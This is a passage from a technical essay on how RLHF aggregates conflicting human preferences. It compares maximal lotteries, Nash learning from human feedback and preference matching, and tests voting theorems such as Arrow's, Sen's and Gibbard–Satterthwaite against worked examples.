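### Maximal lotteries

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer a to b, 55% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. Whichever response is chosen as the winner, a majority prefers another one. A "maximal lottery" avoids choosing a single winner by using a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn.

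To make "beats" precise, define the margin of y over z as the share of annotators who prefer y minus the share who prefer z:

M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y).

The margins here are 0.5 for a over b, 0.1 for b over c, and 0.2 for c over a. Now imagine a game in which two players each name a response. The first player receives the margin of their response over the other player's, and the second player loses the same amount, which makes the game zero-sum. A player who always names a will lose to an opponent who names c, so each does better to randomise. A maximal lottery p is a way of randomising that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does:

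Σ_y Σ_z p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every distribution q.

In a cycle of three, every response must break even against the lottery. For a, the gain from meeting b has to equal the loss from meeting c, and similarly for the others:

0.5 · p(b) = 0.2 · p(c),  0.1 · p(c) = 0.5 · p(a),  0.2 · p(a) = 0.1 · p(b).

The probabilities of a, b and c are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 5, or 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625 (own derivation). Each response's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. Response a has a low probability because it beats b by a large margin. If a were more probable, b would lose on average, and the lottery would no longer balance.

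The Borda order is quite different. The last row of this table assumes that developers compare all pairs equally often, that the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and that β is 0.1 (own derivation).

| | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | c, b, a |
| Average win rate against the other two | 57.5% | 40% | 52.5% | a, c, b |
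| Optimal RLHF policy | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 | a, c, b |

The Borda winner is the least likely response under the maximal lottery. Ranking the responses by their probability in the lottery also summarizes the annotators' choices poorly. That order, c, b, a, would match 60% of the choices between a and c, 45% of those between b and c, and 25% of those between a and b. If an evaluator tested it on equal numbers of each pair, as in the ranking-accuracy tests described earlier, it would score 43%, which is worse than guessing, while the order c, a, b would score 60% (own derivation). Yet no other policy's responses would be preferred to this lottery's more than half the time. So if a policy was meant to be a lottery, a low ranking accuracy doesn't show that it represents its annotators badly.

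When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the five-person colour profile, blue gets 1 and red and green get 0. The policy puts blue first and ties red with green, so it gives no strict ranking, even though majorities support the full order blue, red, green. When there is no Condorcet winner, the policy can give a ranking that misrepresents the annotators.

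If annotators split evenly between two responses, every lottery over the two is maximal, so the definition doesn't choose among them. Halpern and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is otherwise unique for generic margins. They also write that exact copies of a response don't affect the lottery but near-copies can, however close they are. For example, if everyone slightly prefers a near-copy of blue to blue itself, and otherwise treats the two alike, all of blue's probability moves to the copy (own derivation). Users then receive almost the same answer, even though the top-ranked text has changed.

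### Nash learning from human feedback

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that a language model is already a lottery rule, because training turns a population's comparisons into a distribution over responses. This holds only if we fix everything else that affects training, including the reference model and the random seed. The paper proposes training the model towards the maximal lottery instead of the Borda winner.

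A method called Nash learning from human feedback does this. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that people prefer a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The method looks for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

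For one prompt with a finite list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery. A real model has too many possible responses to write out the game, so developers approximate the solution by self-play, in which the policy's responses compete against those from its current or earlier versions. *Jackpot!* also shows that the result still holds when annotators who have no preference choose at random.

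The paper compares the two approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which had to name a favourite colour. Each dataset contained 2,048 simulated comparisons. With the five-person profile, standard RLHF gave red a probability close to 1, and the self-play method did the same for blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF switched from red to blue, while the self-play method still favoured blue.

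The third experiment used a symmetric majority cycle. Self-play gave each colour a probability of about a third, while RLHF settled on green. The Bradley–Terry rewards should be equal in such a cycle, so small accidents of training probably decided the RLHF outcome, as the paper had predicted. The policy ranking is uninformative in both cases, because under self-play it is a near-tie that noise will break, and under RLHF it puts one colour first without any basis in the annotators' preferences. The experiments used one prompt and three one-word answers, so they confirm the theory in a case it covers exactly but provide little evidence about long responses.

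In practice, Nash learning also uses a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Halpern and colleagues subtract τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) from each side's result, where τ plays the part of β, and report that this game has exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium the policy satisfies (own derivation)

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that people prefer y to a response from the policy itself. This is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy with a different reward. Standard RLHF scores a response by a quantity that follows its win rate against whatever responses developers sampled for the comparisons. Nash learning scores it by its win rate against the model's own output, which changes as the model learns.

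The penalty therefore affects the order even if the reference model favours no response. With a uniform reference model, the cycle of a, b and c gives these equilibria (own derivation):

| τ | a | b | c | Policy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 | a, c, b |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.46 | c, a, b |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.63 | c, b, a |

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to uniform, so the win rates are close to the Borda scores and a comes first. As the penalty weakens, a falls to last place. The same comparisons and method produce three rankings, and the annotators' preferences don't determine which is correct. The three policies are easier to interpret as lotteries, because each is a compromise between the reference model and the maximal lottery.

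The penalty also breaks the tie among the responses below a Condorcet winner. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the colour profile gives probabilities of 0.64 for blue, 0.31 for red and 0.05 for green, which happens to match the majority order (own derivation).

### Reproducing a 60/40 split

A maximal lottery isn't proportional. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% prefer the only other one, it gives the first a probability of 1. Xiao and colleagues object to exactly this outcome, and they propose "preference matching" instead. A policy p matches the annotators' preferences if, for every pair of responses,

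p(y) / (p(y) + p(z)) = P(y ≻ z).

With two responses, a matching policy turns a 60/40 split among annotators into a 60/40 split among outputs. With three or more, a matching policy may not exist. Xiao and colleagues prove that it exists if and only if the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If a policy p matches, then the rewards r(y) = log p(y) reproduce every pairwise share. Conversely, if rewards r(y) reproduce every pairwise share, then the policy with probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)) matches.

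If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 69% prefer A to C, the matching policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. If only 60% prefer A to C, as in the earlier example, no policy matches all three pairs. The axiom applies only when a matching policy exists, so it doesn't cover the cycle of a, b and c either.

Matching also depends on how many wordings an answer has (own derivation). If we add an exact copy of the 40% response and annotators split evenly between the copies, the matching ratio becomes 3 : 2 : 2. The probability of the majority's response then falls from 60% to 43%, although no annotator's opinion has changed. So for answers with many wordings, matching preferences between texts is a different goal from matching preferences between answers.

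Matching a 60/40 split is also hard to reconcile with Xiao and colleagues' assumption of one annotator per pair. A policy that matched those single labels would give the losing response almost no probability. The reward model can learn that 40% of people disagree only from several votes on the same pair or by generalising from similar prompts that other people judged (own derivation).

### Does RLHF suppress minority preferences?

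An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), argues that standard RLHF fails to match preferences even if the reward model is perfect. In the extreme case, which the paper calls "preference collapse", the model virtually ignores a minority. In the paper's simplest example, which has no penalty, 51% of annotators prefer one response and the optimal policy always gives it.

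With the usual penalty, the formula that Chen and colleagues use for idealised ranking accuracy shows how far the policy departs from the annotators. The table applies it to two responses that are equally likely under the reference model (own derivation).

| Annotators who prefer the first response | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |
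| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% | 100% |

So the charge holds for the small values of β that developers often use, but not at β = 1 with this reference model. A larger β would push the split towards 50/50 and exaggerate the minority's share.

Xiao, Li and colleagues put more emphasis on the reference model, which has not yet been aligned. The penalty carries this model's bias into the trained policy, where it can favour either the majority or the minority. If the reference model gives the first response probability 0.2 and the second 0.8, and 60% of annotators prefer the first, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives the first only 27% (own derivation), so the response the minority prefers is more common. "Collapse" therefore describes only some of the ways the output can fail to match annotators' preferences.

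To remove the bias, they replace the penalty with a bonus for varied output. The new objective is to maximise

E[r(y) − log π(y)].

The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly. By the same argument as for standard RLHF, the policy that maximizes reward plus entropy is proportional to exp(r(y)), which matches the Bradley–Terry preferences. The paper also proves that no other bonus based on a response's probability produces this match, apart from −log π(y) with added terms that don't affect the solution. The weight on the entropy must be exactly 1, since any other weight would make the policy's probabilities more or less even than the preferences.

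When they applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the text it produced was barely readable. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, was about 2,344, compared with 7 for standard RLHF. They suspect that the cause is the huge number of possible responses, and a rough calculation supports this. If a nonsense text has a reward 20 lower than a good answer's, the target makes it e²⁰, or about 500 million, times less probable. But there are far more than 500 million nonsense texts for every good answer, so the nonsense texts together get nearly all the probability (own derivation). The penalty in standard RLHF prevents this because the reference model already gives nonsense very little probability.

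Their practical version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to responses that resemble natural language. The KL divergence between the trained model and the preferences implied by the reward model fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, which is an improvement but still not a close match. This measure compares the output with the reward model's preferences, so it doesn't show how closely the output follows the split among people.

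In the later paper, Xiao and colleagues state that RLHF satisfies preference matching, but this result, like the one on preference equivalence, leaves out the reference model. They concede in the appendix that policy optimisation with the standard penalty doesn't necessarily preserve the matching distribution. The two papers therefore agree about the model people use.

### Dividing annotators into groups

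For preferences that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, Xiao and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, group preference matching. They divide the annotators into groups whose preferences do fit the model, find each group's matching distribution, and average these distributions in proportion to group size. Such a division always exists because each annotator can form a group alone, and a single strict ranking fits the model in the limit as its top response takes all the probability.

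They also claim that every valid division gives the same average. This is false for two annotators when one ranks the responses a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a (own derivation).

- As one group, the annotators split evenly on every pair. The Bradley–Terry model fits with equal rewards, and the matching distribution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).
- As two groups, one annotator contributes (1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 0, 1). The average is (1/2, 0, 1/2).

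The disagreement doesn't depend on taking a limit. If each annotator instead prefers each response to the next one in their ranking 90% of the time, their separate distributions are about (0.89, 0.10, 0.01) and its reverse, which average to (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). Their pooled preferences are still evenly split on every pair, so the matching distribution is still one third each.

The proof wrongly assumes that a group's matching distribution is always the average of its members' distributions. This is true for two responses: if 60 people want one and 40 want the other, both distributions are 60/40. With three responses, if the group splits evenly on every pair, the matching distribution gives each response the same probability whatever the members' favourites are, so it can differ from the average. The claim is in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, and no corrected version appears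 to be public.

The example that introduces the idea has a related problem. Xiao and colleagues take the three annotators of a majority cycle and group two of them together, one with the ranking y2, y3, y1 and the other with y3, y1, y2. The two split evenly between y2 and y3 and between y2 and y1, so the Bradley–Terry model would have to give all three responses the same reward. But both annotators prefer y3 to y1, so the group doesn't fit the model and the division isn't valid under the paper's own definition (own derivation).

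We could repair the definition by always treating each annotator as a separate group. The target is then the share of annotators who rank each response first, which is also the estimate that Xiao and colleagues suggest using in practice. This is the lottery that draws one annotator at random and gives that person's favourite. It is well defined, but it contradicts ordinary preference matching, which gives each response a probability of one third for the two opposed annotators. The repaired rule gives b zero probability.

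The repaired rule also needs information that pairwise comparisons don't contain. Both populations below produce the earlier cycle, in which 75% prefer a to b, 55% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a (own derivation).

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 30% | 40% |
| a, c, b | 10% | 0% |
| b, c, a | 25% | 15% |
| c, a, b | 35% | 35% |
| c, b, a | 0% | 10% |

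Drawing a random annotator's favourite gives probabilities of (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) in the first population and (0.40, 0.15, 0.45) in the second, so the most common response is a in the first and c in the second. Labellers who rank several responses reveal their favourites, but developers lose this information when they break the rankings into pairs and pool them. They can still calculate a maximal lottery from the pairs alone.

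### Which method serves people better on average?

Comparisons record which response people prefer, but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a method can lose as a result. They assume each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers y to z with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))). The larger η is, the more closely choices follow utilities. (The paper calls this parameter β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) A method's "distortion" is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations.

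Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

At η = 5 this limit is about 2.5, so with enough responses to choose from, even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible utility in some populations. For large η, the maximal lottery reaches this limit, which is roughly η/2. RLHF without a penalty returns the Borda winner, and its distortion is at least about η and at most on the order of η².

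The gap widens when the policy has to stay near a reference model. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning keeps its guarantee of about η/2, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the reference. The distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η, and it can be unlimited if developers don't choose the two responses in a comparison independently. This is partly because Borda scores depend on which responses developers sample, as green's score did in the colour example, while the margins in the game describe each pair separately.

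These worst cases don't show that RLHF loses much utility in ordinary use. A policy can also serve one group badly even when its overall average is good. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) applies the same conversion from preferences to utility within each group of users.

The result favours lotteries only because developers don't know everyone's utilities, and randomising protects against always giving the wrong response. If they did know them, they could do at least as well by always giving the response with the highest average utility, because a lottery's average utility is a weighted average of those of its responses (own derivation).

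### When one answer is better than a lottery

Proportional output satisfies fewer requests than always giving the majority's response, even when the shares are known. If 60% of users want one response and 40% want the other, a model that always gives the majority's response satisfies 60% of requests. A model that matches the split satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% (own derivation). Users in the minority then get the response they want 40% of the time instead of never, while users in the majority get theirs 60% of the time instead of always. Whether that is fairer is a moral question rather than a mathematical one.

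The case for matching also depends on the prompt. Xiao, Li and colleagues require matching only when there is no single correct answer, as when a user asks for a drink suggestion and coffee and tea are both reasonable. If 10% of annotators believe a false claim about a medicine, a model that matches them will repeat it to 10% of patients, which benefits nobody. When a prompt has a single correct answer, the winner reading is the natural one, and a developer has reason to concentrate the probability on that answer, or on its various wordings.

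Even when opinions legitimately differ, drawing one at random may not give the user what they need. Xiao, Li and colleagues describe a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80. A model that matches a 90/10 split recommends the less popular dish to one chain in ten, and no chain can learn the proportions from a single recommendation. A response that reports the split would be more useful.

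Halpern and colleagues list other ways to handle disagreement, such as showing several answers together, writing a consensus statement, or choosing a policy that suits the user's stated preference. If a user has said they want tea, the model can suggest tea every time, regardless of what the majority prefers or what share of the population prefers tea.

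## Which theorems about voting apply to RLHF?

When one model serves people who disagree, some rule has to combine their preferences, and voting theorists have proved that no rule can have every property we might want. Each proof applies to rules with a particular type of output, so which ones apply to RLHF depends on whether we read its result as a ranking, a winner or a lottery.

| Theorem | Output it covers | Conclusion |
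|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Ranking, with or without ties | With three or more candidates, only a dictatorship meets a short list of conditions |
| Bubboloni and Gori | Ranking without ties | A rule can rarely treat all voters alike and all candidates alike |
| Sen | Set of acceptable candidates | Respecting unanimity can conflict with respecting two people's rights |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | One winner | Under almost every rule, some voter can sometimes gain by lying |
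| Gibbard (1977) | Lottery | Lying can pay under almost every lottery rule too |

### Arrow's theorem and the third colour

Arrow's theorem needs only a weak ranking, so proving that a policy never ties adds nothing to what the theorem implies for RLHF.

In the idealised setting of the Borda theorem, where rewards are unconstrained and developers sample all responses equally often, Bradley–Terry fitting meets all but one of Arrow's conditions. It accepts any profile, as long as a small penalty keeps the rewards finite. The rewards give a complete and transitive order, no annotator is a dictator, and a response that everyone prefers to another gets the higher reward. Arrow's theorem therefore implies that reward fitting violates the remaining condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which allows the order of two responses to depend only on how each person orders those two.

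The five-person colour profile shows how. Suppose the two annotators who rank the colours red, green, blue change their minds about green and now rank them red, blue, green, while the other three keep to blue, red, green:

| Ranking of the two red supporters | Red's wins | Blue's wins | Green's wins | Order by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | 7 | 6 | 2 | red, blue, green |
| Red, blue, green | 7 | 8 | 0 | blue, red, green |

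Red's reward goes from about 0.3 above blue's to 0.4 below it (own derivation), even though nobody has changed their preference between red and blue.

Whether this is a fault is debatable. Someone who ranks green between red and blue may well prefer red to blue more strongly than someone who ranks red just above blue. The Borda count uses this hint about strength of preference, and Arrow's condition forbids using it. But the hint depends on which candidates are listed, because adding clones of green would count the same opinion several times.

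Replacing the votes with majority labels doesn't restore independence. In the original profile, blue beats both other colours, so it comes first. If one of blue's supporters switches to ranking the colours green, blue, red, a majority now prefers green to blue. The majorities then form a cycle, so all three colours tie, although everybody still orders red and blue as before (own derivation).

Arrow's theorem guarantees that a violation exists but doesn't establish how common violations are. If five annotators rank three responses at random, the Borda count reverses the majority's order of a given pair in 2% of profiles and ties the pair in another 11% (own derivation). In the remaining 87%, the third response doesn't change which of the two ranks higher.

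The policy ranking can also violate unanimity. In the earlier example with β = 5, the policy made green more probable than red, although all five annotators prefer red, because green was more probable under the reference model. As β grows, the policy's order approaches the reference model's order whatever the annotators prefer. A fixed order satisfies independence and has no dictator among the annotators, but only because it doesn't depend on their preferences (own derivation). Every ranking rule violates at least one of Arrow's conditions, so the theorem doesn't identify a defect peculiar to RLHF. Developers can choose which condition to give up.

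### Another condition with the same name

Economists and machine learning researchers also use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It concerns a single set of choice probabilities and requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same whichever other options are available.

Every policy with positive probabilities meets this condition. If we restrict it to a set S of responses and rescale, the new probability of y is π(y)/Σ_{s∈S} π(s). The sum is the same for every response in S, so it cancels in the ratio of y's probability to z's, which is still π(y)/π(z).

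Arrow's condition is about changing people's preferences over a fixed set of candidates, whereas Luce's is about changing the candidates under a fixed policy. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the original colour profile gives an optimal policy of about 0.51 for red, 0.38 for blue and 0.11 for green. Removing green and rescaling gives 0.58 and 0.42, so red is still 1.36 times as probable as blue. But if the developers had never offered green, blue would have won 60% of the comparisons, and the trained policy would have been 0.60 for blue and 0.40 for red (own derivation). The trained policy satisfies Luce's condition, but which of red and blue is more probable depends on whether green was included in training.

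Even Luce's condition assumes that software removes a text and then rescales the probabilities of all the remaining ones by the same factor. Blocking a token during generation doesn't do this. In the earlier two-token example, B1 had a probability of 0.36, A1 had 0.33 and A2 had 0.27. If a filter blocks token 2 after A, all of A2's probability goes to A1, which rises to 0.60 and overtakes B1 (own derivation).

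### What strictness rules out

Requiring a ranking without ties affects whether a voting rule can be both anonymous and neutral. A rule is anonymous if it doesn't matter who cast which ballot, and neutral if renaming the candidates simply renames them in the result. In *Anonymous and neutral majority rules*, Bubboloni and Gori (2014) study when a rule can be both, for committees whose members each submit a ranking without ties and want the same kind of ranking back.

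Bubboloni and Gori prove that such a rule exists if and only if every prime factor of the number of voters is larger than the number of candidates.

Three voters in a majority cycle show why the condition matters. Their rankings are:

- a, b, c
- b, c, a
- c, a, b

Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a turns the first ballot into b, c, a, the second into c, a, b, and the third into a, b, c. These are the same three ballots cast by different voters, so an anonymous rule must return the same result as before. A neutral rule must also apply the renaming to its result, so a, b, c would have to become b, c, a. A rule that is both anonymous and neutral therefore can't return a, b, c. The same argument rules out every other strict ranking, because the renaming changes all of them.

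The construction works whenever a prime number p divides the number of voters and is no larger than the number of candidates. The voters form p equal groups, and each group has the previous group's ranking with the names of p chosen candidates rotated by one step. Rotating those names again on every ballot just turns each group's ballots into the next group's.

If the number of voters and m!, where m is the number of candidates, have no common factor above 1, then no renaming that changes any candidate's name can leave the collection of ballots unchanged. Suppose some renaming does leave it unchanged, and let k be the number of times we must repeat it to give every candidate its old name back. A strict ballot returns to its original form only when every name does, so the ballots fall into loops of exactly k, and k divides the number of voters. It also divides m!, as the repeat length of any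 rearrangement of m names does. So k must be 1, which means the renaming changed nothing. A rule can therefore choose any result for one version of each profile and rename that result for the other versions.

Few electorates qualify:

| Number of candidates | Electorates of 2 to 13 voters for which such a rule exists |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 |
| 3 or 4 | 5, 7, 11, 13 |
| 5 or 6 | 7, 11, 13 |
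| 7 to 10 | 11, 13 |
| 11 or 12 | 13 |

Five annotators and three colours do qualify. Bubboloni and Gori's counting formula gives 6⁴², or about 5 × 10³², anonymous and neutral rules for this case that always return a strict order (own derivation). The Borda count isn't one of them, since it can tie red and blue at seven wins each. The ballots contain enough information to break that tie, for instance by ranking blue above red because three of the five annotators prefer it.

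The condition always fails when there are at least two voters and at least as many candidates as voters, because the number of voters then divides m!. A language model has far more possible responses than any electorate has members. So if every annotator ranked all the possible responses, no rule could treat the annotators alike, treat the responses alike, and always return a strict order. Even for two responses, no such rule would have existed for the 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, because they might have split 20 to 20.

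So Xiao and colleagues would still have faced the conflict between their strict definition and the ties in reward learning if they had chosen another impartial rule. Real preference data also contain less information than full rankings. Bubboloni and Gori point out that if all voters name only their favourite, and it is the same one, no impartial rule can put the rest in order.

A developer who insists on a strict ranking therefore has to give up some impartiality. *Symmetric majority rules* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) describes two ways to do this. Voters can belong to subcommittees with different powers, such as a president who breaks ties and a group of ordinary members. Candidates can belong to classes that the rule treats differently. A rule that always produces a strict ranking can treat voters within each subcommittee equally, treat candidates within each class equally, and respect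 large enough majorities if and only if no whole number from 2 to the size of the largest class divides the size of every subcommittee.

The condition always holds when there is a lone president, who forms a subcommittee of one. It also holds when every candidate is in its own class, since 1! = 1. RLHF is closer to the second case, because the reference model breaks ties in the policy and the random seed breaks ties in the rewards.

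Asking for a winner instead of a full ranking helps only slightly. Suppose two annotators rank three responses a, b, c and b, a, c. Swapping the names a and b leaves the ballots unchanged, so a rule that treats the annotators equally and the responses equally can't choose a or b and has to choose c, which both annotators rank last (own derivation). Bubboloni and Gori credit Hervé Moulin with the general result: if the rule may never choose a response that everyone ranks below the same other response, the full condition on common factors applies again.

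A lottery avoids the problem because it can give tied responses equal probabilities. In the three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third, which treats all voters and all responses alike.

### Can annotators gain by lying?

Annotators can exploit the Borda count, and the example that violated Arrow's independence condition shows how. Suppose the two supporters of red really rank the colours red, blue, green. If everyone is honest, blue beats red by 8 points to 7. If both supporters claim to prefer green to blue, red wins by 7 to 6. If only one does, red and blue tie at 7, so one false report is enough when ties go to red (own derivation). Annotators have a reason to misreport their views on green because those reports affect how red and blue are ranked.

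The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every rule that picks one winner without using chance, can elect any of at least three candidates, and isn't a dictatorship. Under any such rule, there is some profile in which one voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. An and Du (2026) stress in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the theorem also covers rules that a neural network has learned from data. The theorem applies most directly to a model that always gives its most probable response.

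When responses are sampled, a lie changes their probabilities instead of the winner. With β = 1 and a uniform reference model, honest reports in the example above give blue a probability of 0.60, red 0.40 and green 0. If one supporter of red lies, red and blue each get 0.47 and green gets 0.05. Let that person's utility be 1 for red, 0 for green and u for blue. Lying raises their expected utility if u is below 7/12, or about 0.58, and lowers it if u is above that (own derivation).

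A separate theorem, published by Allan Gibbard in 1977, covers voting rules that choose the winner by lottery. Suppose there are at least three candidates, the lottery never selects a candidate whom everyone ranks below some other candidate, and no voter can ever raise their expected utility by lying. Then the rule must be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter according to fixed probabilities and selects that voter's favourite. Ordinary RLHF with a penalty falls outside this version of the theorem because it gives every response some probability, including responses that everyone ranks below some other response. Annotators can still gain by lying, as the calculation shows.

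If each annotator forms a separate group, Xiao and colleagues' group preference matching also reduces to a random dictatorship in which everyone has an equal chance of being chosen. Annotators would therefore gain nothing by lying, provided that developers asked them directly for their favourites. But this target ignores everything below each annotator's first choice. If every annotator had a different favourite but the same second choice, that second choice would get no probability.

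Manipulation is harder to define when the output is a ranking, because we have to know which of two wrong rankings an annotator would prefer. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, assume that people prefer whichever ranking puts fewer pairs in the wrong order, a count known as the Kemeny distance. Under this assumption, they find non-dictatorial rules that give nobody a reason to misreport their ranking, although the ones they propose for any number of candidates give one person much more influence than the others. They also cite an earlier proof that only dictatorships prevent manipulation if people's preferences over rankings can vary more widely.

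The Kemeny distance fits language models poorly. It treats someone who ranks three responses A, B, C as indifferent between the orders B, A, C and A, C, B, because each differs from their ranking on one pair. But if a policy produces its top-ranked response far more often than the others, that person would clearly prefer the order with A on top (own derivation). The positive results of Athanasoglou and colleagues therefore offer little reassurance about annotators who care what users see.

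All these results require at least three candidates. Athanasoglou and colleagues note that with two candidates and an odd number of voters, majority rule treats voters and candidates alike and gives nobody a reason to lie. Reward fitting agrees with majority rule in this case because it gives the higher reward to the response with more votes. But even when a dataset has only two responses per prompt, an annotator can misreport one pair to influence the order of another, because the reward model applies what it learns about one pair to other responses.

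Researchers disagree about how much manipulation matters in practice. Dai and Fleisig consider it "a less pressing concern" in RLHF because there are so many alternatives and the output is a set of scores. They suspect that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are more common problems. An and Du take manipulation more seriously, since annotators, red-teamers and users may all want to steer a model. They recommend accounting for it in data collection, including in how developers pay annotators and select comparisons. They also suggest measuring how often a coalition of limited size can change the result, and training aggregation rules against simulated attacks.

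Having many possible responses doesn't by itself remove the incentive to lie, because the rewards depend on the few responses that annotators compare. The colour example also shows that scores are as open to manipulation as winners are. Annotators' ignorance probably offers better protection against lying. To gain from lying, they need some idea of what the others will report and which responses will appear, and a contractor who labels a few hundred unrelated prompts has neither. Organised groups of users who rate a deployed model's answers on one political topic are in a better position to gain from it. These arguments are about incentives and are not evidence that annotators lie.

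### Does Arrow's theorem rule out a democratic RLHF?

Mishra argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that Arrow's theorem implies there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI systems through a democratic process. This doesn't follow, because the theorem doesn't establish how many acceptable rules remain once we relax one of its conditions. Other requirements can leave exactly one rule, such as majority rule when there are two candidates and an odd number of voters.

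Mishra also describes the democratic norm at stake as treating every annotator equally. This condition, called anonymity, isn't one of Arrow's. Arrow's ban on dictators is much weaker, as Mishra notes in a footnote, because a rule that gives all the power to two people out of a thousand would satisfy it. The Borda and Copeland rules treat all annotators equally, so Arrow's theorem can't show that equal treatment is impossible. Equal treatment conflicts only with the demand for a strict and neutral ranking.

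A better argument for Mishra's position is that reasonable voting rules can select different outputs from the same rankings. In his example, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. He writes that plurality selects output 1 and majority rule selects output 2, but he seems to have swapped the two. Plurality selects output 2, which has the most first places. Output 1 wins if we eliminate output 3 and transfer its votes. No output beats both of the others head-to-head, because the majority preferences form a cycle (own derivation).

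The example still supports his practical recommendation, which doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. If two companies can hire the same annotators and end up with different models because they combine the answers differently, each should state its voting rule in the model's documentation.

### Sen's theorem and private preferences

Mishra's second argument uses Sen's theorem to conclude that a model trained democratically can't respect every user's private preferences. Sen requires that a voting rule never choose y if everyone prefers x to y. He also requires that at least two people each have a protected pair of candidates that differ only in something private to that person. If that person prefers one candidate in the pair to the other, the rule can't choose the other. Sen proved that for some combinations of preferences, these requirements rule out every candidate.

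Mishra's illustration has three possible outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. A's right excludes output 1 in favour of output 3, and B's right excludes output 3 in favour of output 2. Output 2 remains, and no shared preference excludes it because B ranks it first, so the example contains no conflict. A conflict would arise only if B ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3, because both annotators would then prefer 1 to 2 (own derivation). That would be an odd ranking for someone whom Mishra describes as eager to deny that the party is fascist.

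A version closer to Sen's original example, which was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, does work. Suppose a writing assistant can show an explicit story to Anna, to Ben or to nobody. Anna would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Ben read it. Ben would most like Anna to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

- Whether Anna reads the story is her business, and she prefers nobody to herself, so her right excludes showing it to Anna.
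- Whether Ben reads it is his business, and he prefers himself to nobody, so his right excludes showing it to nobody.
- Both would rather show it to Anna than to Ben, so unanimity excludes showing it to Ben.

In this example the candidates are assignments of responses to people, not responses to a single prompt. A response that everybody receives isn't private to anyone. If two users want different things from one shared response, at least one will be disappointed, but this is true without Sen's theorem.

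This weakens Mishra's recommendation to build models for narrower groups of users. Separate models help people who care only about their own responses, because each person can get what they want. Sen's conflict arises when people also care about what others receive, as Anna and Ben do, and personalisation doesn't resolve it (own derivation). Sen's theorem is therefore relevant to disputes about what a model should be allowed to tell other people, but it doesn't show that every model must violate some private preference of every user.

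To apply the theorem to a policy, we must also define the chosen set. If the set contains every response with positive probability, almost any language model violates unanimity, because it will occasionally produce a response that everyone considers worse than another. If the set contains only the most probable response, we are again reading the policy as a winner.

### Do the differences from an election matter?

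RLHF does differ from voting in the ways Dai and Fleisig describe (sparse comparisons, unlimited responses and the need to generalise), but these differences do less to exempt it from Arrow's theorem than they might seem to.

Arrow's theorem still applies when comparisons are sparse. Suppose each annotator has a full ranking in mind and reports only some pairs from it. Once we fix the random seed and who sees which pairs, the full rankings determine the reports, and the reports determine the rewards. The whole process is then a function from full rankings to an order of the responses, so the theorem covers it. Collecting less information can only add failures, such as rewards that violate a unanimous preference because nobody was asked about that pair (own derivation).

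An unlimited number of responses doesn't help either, because Arrow's argument works on any three of them.

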